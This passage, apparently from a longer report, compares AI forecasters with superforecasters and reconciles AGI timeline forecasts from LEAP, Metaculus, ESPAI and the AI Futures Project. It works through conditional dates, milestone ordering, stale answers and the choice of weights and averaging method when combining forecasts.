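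ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from data such as share prices, and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above them on the market questions. The superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

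On the market questions, entrants can see the market's price. *The copier line* compares each of 527 entrants with a forecaster who repeats that price; 442 did worse, and none demonstrably did better. A busy market is hard for anyone to beat, so this doesn't mean that AI has no skill, but a system could earn a good score there mostly by copying. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that an AI tied to market prices has to move whenever the market overreacts. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, and it admits that it has few comparisons of its own with AI.

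Nearly all of this evidence comes from forecasts about the next few months. The questions in the spring tournament resolved by May, and typically asked things like how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file to go public by March. An AI can answer such questions by reading the news, looking up how often similar things happen and assuming that little will change. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard instructions, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That is sensible advice for most questions, but the status quo has been a bad guide to AI progress. AI forecasters gave their 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem a few weeks or months before OpenAI published its solution.

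AI's long-range forecasts are hard to test. Researchers can't ask today's models to forecast 2026 as if it were 2010, because the models' training data contain the answer. A model trained only on old text could try, but it would be a different and probably weaker forecaster. AI forecasters have no more of a track record than people on questions that resolve in 2050.

An AI's forecast may not be independent of these sources either. It draws on the same published surveys, Metaculus medians and market prices a reader is trying to combine, and AI systems now trade on the markets. Averaging an AI's date for AGI with those sources would count some of them twice.

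## Reconciling the forecasts for human-level AI, step by step

LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, while the median on Metaculus is now April 2030. Conditions attached to the dates, different definitions and the months between the two forecasts could each explain part of the 20-year gap, but correcting for them one at a time leaves the gap about as large.

### Step 1: remove the conditions

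The LEAP experts' dates are conditional on most panelists eventually agreeing that AGI exists. Without that condition, their 50% date moves from 2050 to about 2056 and their 25% date from 2039 to about 2042.

The November forecasts from the AI Futures Project assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the team attached no probability to one. If there were a 25% chance of a slowdown that rules out AI better than top experts before 2028, Lifland and colleagues' range of 35–65% would fall to 26–49%. Nobody has estimated how much ESPAI's instruction to assume undisrupted science affects its dates, so they stay unadjusted.

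Metaculus' question has no such condition. In early 2025, its forecasters gave only a 1.7% chance that general AI would arrive after 2199. LEAP's median expert gives a 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI before 2100. The two groups disagree about whether it will happen as well as when.

### Step 2: put the milestones in order

The next check is whether any source gives a stricter milestone an earlier date than a looser one.

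| Looser milestone | Stricter milestone | 50% dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | General AI (Metaculus) | September 2027, November 2030 | In order, and also at 25% and 75% |
| AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | Better than top experts at virtually everything (AI Futures Project) | During 2027; 35–65% chance before 2028 | In order, if the author who gave 65% thinks the AI researcher at least as likely |
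| AGI (LEAP) | High-level machine intelligence (ESPAI) | 2056, 2047 | Wrong order, but different people answered |
| Full automation of labor (ESPAI) | High-level machine intelligence (ESPAI) | 2116, 2047 | Wrong order, unless respondents read "task" narrowly |

Two other Metaculus forecasts seem to conflict at first. On a Metaculus page from between July and October 2026, the median forecast of 357 people was that superintelligent AI would follow weakly general AI by 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030. That is ten months before the median date for general AI, although superintelligence is usually considered the harder milestone.

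But medians of lopsided forecasts don't add up like that. The forecast for the delay puts a 25% chance on more than 117 months, and the forecast for weakly general AI also has a long tail. If we combine the full distributions and treat the two waits as independent, the median for superintelligence is around the end of 2031. That is about a year after general AI, so the two are in the right order.

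Several rows from the original comparison don't belong in a combined figure. The Kalshi and Polymarket contracts pay on an announcement, and the AI researcher forecast could come true while AI is still poor at other desk jobs. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question uses the same rules, so including it would count that question twice, and it has only 23 traders.

### Step 3: deal with old answers

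Arithmetic can correct a forecast for time that has passed without the event. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. It had not arrived by October 2026, so scaling the remaining 75% up to 100% moves the median to the date by which the original forecast gave a 62.5% chance, about 2034. The actual median in autumn 2026 was November 2030, so news had brought the forecast forward by more than three years.

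No formula corrects an old survey for news its respondents hadn't heard. ESPAI's answers date from October 2023, so the main calculation below excludes them and a variant includes them. The main calculation uses LEAP's answers, from April and May 2026, as given, and variants test other treatments.

### Step 4: measure what is left

The table applies each correction to the gap between LEAP's experts and Metaculus.

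| Correction | LEAP experts | Metaculus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2050 | April 2030 | 20 years |
| Use Metaculus' forecast from about the same time | 2050 | February 2033 | 17 years |
| Remove LEAP's condition | 2056 | February 2033 | 23 years |
| Allow for different definitions | 2056 | Mid-2028 to early 2034 | 22 to 28 years |
| Allow the panel up to five years to recognise AGI | 2051 to 2056 | Mid-2028 to early 2034 | 17 to 28 years |

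The February 2033 forecast is as of June. Forecasts from earlier in the year were similar. A Metaculus page saved in late February showed April 2033, and one saved in mid-March showed September 2032.

The allowance for definitions is a judgement because Metaculus has no question on LEAP's version of AGI, but other Metaculus questions give a range. LEAP's AGI must be good at every desk job, so it is harder than weakly general AI, for which the June median on Metaculus was June 2028. It should be no harder than superintelligence, which would come about a year after general AI if the delay forecast in June was similar to the one forecast in autumn. The Metaculus crowd's date for LEAP's milestone should therefore lie between mid-2028 and early 2034.

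The allowance of up to five years is a guess at the delay that LEAP's panelists built into their dates.

After these adjustments, the gap is 17 to 28 years, compared with 20 at the start. Matching the survey dates narrowed it by three years, and removing LEAP's condition widened it by six. Matching the definitions could widen it further, because Metaculus requires a robot and LEAP doesn't. The remaining gap comes mostly from who answered, though the form of the questions may also contribute.

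The gap is also large when measured in probability. By mid-2041, Metaculus' June forecast reaches 75%, while LEAP's experts are at about 25%.

### Step 5: combine the forecasts

Only LEAP's experts and Metaculus have recent forecasts with a full set of dates for roughly similar milestones. Combining them requires a probability for every year, so the calculation draws a curve through each source's published dates, assuming that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. It uses the Metaculus forecast from between July and October 2026, because the more recent one has no 25% or 75% date.

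LEAP's experts put the probability of human-level AI by 2039 at 20%, and Metaculus puts it at about 80%, so the equally weighted average reaches 50% in that year. The mean, the median and the mean of log-odds all give this date because the two forecasts are equally far from 50% on opposite sides.

The methods give different results when the weights are unequal or there is a third source. This table gives the 50% date in each case.

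| Sources and weights | Mean of probabilities | Mean of log-odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts and Metaculus, equally | 2039 | 2039 | 2039 |
| Metaculus counts three times | 2033 | 2034 | 2030 |
| LEAP experts count three times | 2048 | 2046 | 2056 |
| Add the AI Futures Project, equally | 2033 | 2034 | 2030 |
| Add ESPAI's date for every task, equally | 2041 | 2040 | 2047 |
| Add ESPAI's merged date for tasks and occupations, equally | 2049 | 2047 | 2056 |

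The row for the AI Futures Project relies on an assumed 80% chance by the early 2030s, because the team published only a range for the end of 2027. A higher figure is hard to justify given how unsure some of the forecasters recently were. In August, Eli Lifland and colleagues each gave a range for an earlier milestone, AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The date by which they saw a 90% chance of reaching it was April 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Brendan Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

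The dates in the table run from 2030 to 2056. The next table shows how much each judgement call contributes. Every row uses the mean of probabilities except the one that compares averaging methods.

| Judgement call | Options compared | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's condition | Keep it, or remove it | 2038 to 2039 |
| Time the panel takes to recognise AGI | Five years, or none | 2036 to 2039 |
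| Age of the answers | Halve the LEAP experts' remaining wait, or take both sources from spring and early summer 2026 | 2035 to 2041 |
| Averaging method | Log-odds, or median, with LEAP's experts counting three times | 2046 to 2056 |
| Weights | Metaculus counts three times, or LEAP's experts do | 2033 to 2048 |
| Third source | AI Futures Project, or ESPAI's merged date | 2033 to 2049 |

The choice of sources changes the combined date most, by 16 years, and the weights change it almost as much. These are one decision, because leaving a source out gives it a weight of zero. Removing LEAP's condition shifts LEAP's own median by six years but the combined date by only one. By 2039 the Metaculus curve is rising slowly and the condition takes only five points off LEAP's 25%, so a small shift in the date makes up the difference.

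An outlying source also affects the methods differently. The two means are never more than two years apart here, but the median can jump by a decade because it depends on whichever source is in the middle.

We can't yet determine from track records how much weight to give each forecast. LEAP's experts have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which is a reason to give their forecasts less weight, but the Epoch AI comparison of people who forecast early and late dates doesn't show how much less.

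### Dashboards that average several forecasts

Some websites do this kind of averaging automatically. *Timeline* (2026), a web page that tracks AGI predictions, describes a Goodheart Labs dashboard that combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi. On 23 May 2026, the dashboard's forecast for AGI was 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043. *Timeline* criticizes the dashboard for mixing differently worded questions, including some about Turing tests, so the forecast doesn't use a single definition of AGI.

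A dashboard keeps its forecasts current by reading its sources continuously, but it does worse on the other steps. Kalshi's contracts depend on what OpenAI announces and stop at the end of 2029. None of the three sources is a survey of experts, so the dashboard leaves out the people who expect human-level AI latest.

The combined date of 2031 suggests a problem with the ordering step, because it is earlier than the forecasts on both Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus' median for general AI that spring was around the start of 2033, and Manifold's copy of the question had an expected year of 2036. Easier questions or the announcement contracts must have pulled the combined date forward.

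The dashboard's interval also looks too narrow. A smooth curve through Metaculus' June dates has an 80% interval from late 2027 to about 2057, almost twice as wide. Combining a forecast with others that disagree with it should normally widen the range. Averaging the dates instead of the probabilities for each year could narrow it, though the dashboard may have reached its figure some other way.

### Reviews that weigh sources by hand

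Epoch AI took more care in a literature review that included a Metaculus forecast from October 2022. Its staff separated forecasts based on explicit models from those based on judgement. They estimated how likely each model's assumptions were to be essentially right and how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated. They then averaged these estimates across the team and used the averages as weights to combine the forecasts.

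| | Range of 50% dates | Method of combining | Combined 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 2052 to after 3000 | Weighted mean of probabilities | 2089 |
| Five judgement-based forecasts | 2039 to 2060 | Weighted mean of log-odds | 2045 |

Members of a small team can disagree widely about which sources to trust. One person gave 83% of the weight for models to researcher Ajeya Cotra's method, which estimates how much computing power a human-like intelligence would need. Another gave it 42% and put more on a method that extends Laplace's rule of succession.

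Epoch AI warned that the combined dates depended on the weights, and even more on the method of combining them. Its published figures for the models support this. Cotra's model has exactly half the weight and a median of 2052, and the next median is 2064. A weighted median would therefore fall between those two years instead of in 2089. With equal weights, the average chance by 2100 is 44%, so the 50% date falls after 2100.

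The judgement-based forecasts are much closer together, and equal weights would only lower their combined chance of human-level AI by 2050 from 57% to 53%. The method of combining forecasts is important when models have tails that stretch for centuries, but choosing and weighting the sources matters more in the comparison of LEAP and Metaculus.

The review has two weaknesses when checked against the earlier steps. Its forecasts describe different milestones, from passing a Turing test to transforming the economy, as Epoch AI acknowledges. They also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts. Holden Karnofsky's forecast draws on several of the models in the review, and Samotsvety's forecasters were chosen partly for their good results on Metaculus, another of the sources.

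80,000 Hours avoids some of these problems by comparing only the dates by which each group gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving. This leaves out the distant tails, where the sources disagree most, but the dates still range from 2026 for the leaders of AI companies to 2047 for the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, with a middle value of 2029. The author puts some weight on every group and concludes only that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility.

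### Asking people who disagree to find out why

None of these methods can explain why two informed groups give different forecasts for the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, tried to find out by bringing the two sides together in April and May 2023, in a follow-up to its Persuasion Tournament. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* and a longer report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe the project.

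The 22 participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Half were experts worried about AI, and their median forecast was 20%. The other half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and their median was 0.12%. Everyone was forecasting the same event at the same time, so the corrections in steps 1 to 3 would not narrow this gap.

The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's forecasts for 2100. The researchers valued each question by how much a person expected to learn from the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's data page gives the example of Eve, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance of a deadly cyberattack of a certain size before 2030, but her estimate of the risk of catastrophe would stay at 3% whether or not the attack happened, so the question has no value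 for her.

A crux can matter to one person without helping to settle a dispute. Two people can expect a near-term question to bring their forecasts closer only if they disagree about its likely answer. Suppose a worried expert's forecast is 20%, and would rise to 32% if a dangerous capability appeared by 2030 and fall to 12% if it didn't. If the expert gives the capability a 40% chance, the forecast will move either way, but the expert expects it to average 20%. If a sceptic also gives the capability a 40% chance, neither expects the gap to shrink. If the sceptic gives it only 20%, the sceptic expects the worried expert's forecast to fall to 16% on average.

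The groups mostly agreed about the near term, which helps to explain why neither side moved much towards the other during the study. Resolving one of the best cruxes would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence that the split came from different expectations about the longer term and from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. It found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had misunderstood or failed to engage with each other's arguments.

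The groups agreed about more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both gave a roughly 90% chance that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant work by 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics expect serious trouble eventually. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as extinction or a collapse in population or wellbeing, over the next thousand years, while the worried group gave 40%. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about speed, as it is for AGI.

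The study had only 22 participants, half chosen because they were worried about AI and half because they weren't, so it can't show what typical experts think. It is better evidence of how persistent a disagreement can be. The journal version is Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025).

The institute also tested conditional trees, a way of finding better cruxes. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which developments would change their minds, and arranged the resulting questions into branches by date. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would affect their forecast of extinction. The questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Such questions might make future disputes easier to settle, but these are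 about extinction, and nobody has built a conditional tree for the date of AGI.

### Whether to publish one figure

The combined date of 2039 doesn't represent anyone's view particularly well. LEAP's experts give about an 11% chance that the milestone arrives between 2037 and 2041, and the Metaculus crowd gives about 8%. Someone who plans around 2039 is probably too late if Metaculus is right and too early if LEAP's experts are.

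A combined probability can be just as awkward. *Roots of Disagreement* reports on two groups whose medians average 10%, but averaging the medians in log-odds gives 1.7%. It may be that no participant holds either view. Publishing 10% as the "expert forecast" would hide that half the participants think the risk is twice as high and the rest think it is negligible.

ESPAI's forecasts for the automation of every occupation are split in the same way, and Adamczewski advises against publishing only the 50% date. A report can instead give at least two points on the curve and, where there is room, the range of individual answers.

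But Adamczewski merged the survey's two questions because people who are offered several headline results pick the one they prefer, and the same reasoning supports giving a single forecast. Without a combined forecast, whoever quotes the numbers chooses the weights.

A stronger reply is that people have to make decisions. A government can set only one budget for preparing for AGI, and any budget implies some view of how likely AGI is. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to boarding a plane that 30% of experts think will explode, where the lack of consensus wouldn't be a reason to ignore the warning.

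A decision often doesn't require an exact probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would save $20 million if AGI arrives before 2035. It is worth buying if the chance of that is above 5%. Metaculus' curve gives about 70% and LEAP's gives about 11%, although the LEAP figure is extrapolated from later dates. Both are above 5%, so the precaution is worth buying under either forecast.

If the precaution would save just $2 million, buying it makes sense only when the chance is above 50%, and the two sources lead to opposite decisions. Their equal average is 41%, so the buyer should decline, but giving Metaculus three times the weight raises it to 55%, so the buyer should accept. The buyer has to choose weights and should state them.
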